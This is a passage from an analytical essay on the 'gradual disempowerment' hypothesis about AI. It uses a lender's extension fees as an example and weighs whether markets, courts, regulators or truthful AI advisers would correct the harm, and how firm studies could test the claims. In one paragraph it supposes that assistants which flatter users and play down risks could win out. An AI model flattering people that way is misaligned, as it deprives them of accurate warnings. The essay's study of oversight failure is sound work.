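Jedlička seems right that the process wouldn't be smooth, but we can't infer from this where it would end. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. He also thinks events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. Expecting powerful AI could provoke resistance to disempowerment, but it could also speed up disempowerment through anticipatory disinvestment. This resembles his example of a rumor that ruins a sound bank because customers believe it and withdraw their money. Much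 then depends on whether people organize before they lose their leverage.

### Would markets, courts and regulators step in?

The extension fees could be stopped without relying on loan officers. A regulator could cap them, borrowers could sue, and another lender could advertise loans without them. Most corrections of harmful business practices probably come from outside the company.

The co-author's essay calls one version of this reply a shell game. Economists expect the state to redistribute income if wages collapse, people who study the state expect democratic culture to hold it accountable, and people who study culture expect markets or laws to fix problems in culture. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but all these systems currently depend on people, so they could weaken together.

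This is the problem of correlated errors on a larger scale. If a regulator, a court and the press each have a 30% chance of missing a harmful practice, and their misses are unrelated, all three miss it 2.7% of the time. If all three rely on the same AI to read the lender's records, and it treats falling defaults as a good sign, the chance that they all miss the practice could be close to 30%. We don't know whether outside checks would become this similar, and a regulator could prevent some of the overlap by interviewing borrowers.

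Another commenter on the essay asks why modern economies support so many people who don't work if institutions only serve people they need. Children, pensioners and people with severe disabilities often get a lot of help. One answer is that the people who do work care about them and have enough power to insist that they get help. That explains the current support, but it doesn't settle what would happen if hardly anyone worked. Countries that live on oil or minerals are a discouraging precedent, though some of them treat their citizens generously.

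*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that people would still own the companies and could tax whatever AI earns, and that extreme concentration of wealth and power among a few people is much more likely than everyone losing control. Defenders of the disempowerment argument answer that property rights and taxes depend on the state, so people would have to rely on it more just as it needed them less. Which side is right might not matter much to the borrowers in the example, since the lender's shareholders would stay in charge either way.

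### Could AI report what employees conceal?

Employees hide bad news to protect their careers, as Argyris described and several of the case reports confirmed. An AI with access to the lender's records has no career to protect, and it could tell the board that some borrowers are falling behind on rent in order to pay the fees. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues more generally that if developers make AI truthful and well aligned, leaders will have advisers who warn them of a coming disaster, and that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. It adds that handing decisions to such an AI might even be a good idea, since people are often selfish and incompetent. *Who's in Charge?* similarly holds that deferring to AI isn't harmful in itself, and that the harm depends on whether people end up with a distorted picture of reality, or with judgments and actions that aren't really their own.

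Defenders of the hypothesis ask whom the AI would be aligned with. The lender's AI works for the lender and may truthfully report that defaults are down, but somebody would have to ask it about the rent. A warning also achieves nothing if managers ignore it, as they ignored the lawyers' advice on Robodebt.

Suppose instead that everyone has a loyal AI adviser, including the borrowers. One of the paper's co-authors, commenting on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, says even this wouldn't necessarily solve collective action problems. Every lender might prefer a market without extension fees, but a lender that drops them alone gives up $880,000 a year. The co-author is unsure whether smarter advisers would negotiate a joint ban or just get better at bargaining for an advantage. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more hopeful because the most powerful governments and AI companies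 are few and deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain.

It guesses that the disempowerment of all people despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. But it also describes how truthful AI could lose out. People may prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, and companies that sell what people prefer will then spend less on truthfulness.

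The argument that a gradual problem leaves time to respond works much better against the first claim than the second. Losses from misread incomes grow until someone investigates, but extension fees keep raising the lender's profit, so its managers may never see a problem to respond to.

### What studies of firms can and can't test

Researchers could study competitive pressure by comparing the growth of firms that fully replaced people at some decision nodes with that of similar firms that kept them. The rehiring surveys already suggest that replacement doesn't always benefit firms, at least at first. Anticipatory disinvestment should also be measurable, for example as lower training budgets for jobs that AI can't yet do. A recession could also lower those budgets, so researchers would need to compare jobs that managers expect AI to take over with jobs they expect to last.

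Researchers could also test whether implicit influence fades, though none of the studies of firms described so far measured this. A lender with many branches could record how often staff objections lead to a change of practice, before and after it automates. If the hypothesis is right, managers should accept objections less often as they need the objectors less, even when the objections are equally good.

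Experiments with planted errors, random audits and records of overrides test the first claim, that organizations lose the ability to notice departures from their goals, but they provide little evidence about the second. An auditor would count the lender's extension fees as correct decisions, because the AI did what the lender wanted. Testing the second claim requires measuring an outcome the organization doesn't target, such as how many borrowers fall behind on rent, and people will disagree about which outcomes to choose. 80,000 Hours lists a related proposal from Kulveit and colleagues to develop measures of how much influence people and AI each have over economies, politics and culture.

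Studies of firms mostly can't test the last two steps. A study of lenders can't show whether weaker influence over employers would spread to elections or culture, or whether the process would become irreversible. Brown's warning that an industry could run out of experts to rehire applies even more to a whole society, so even if every firm reversed its mistakes, that wouldn't prove that a society could do the same.
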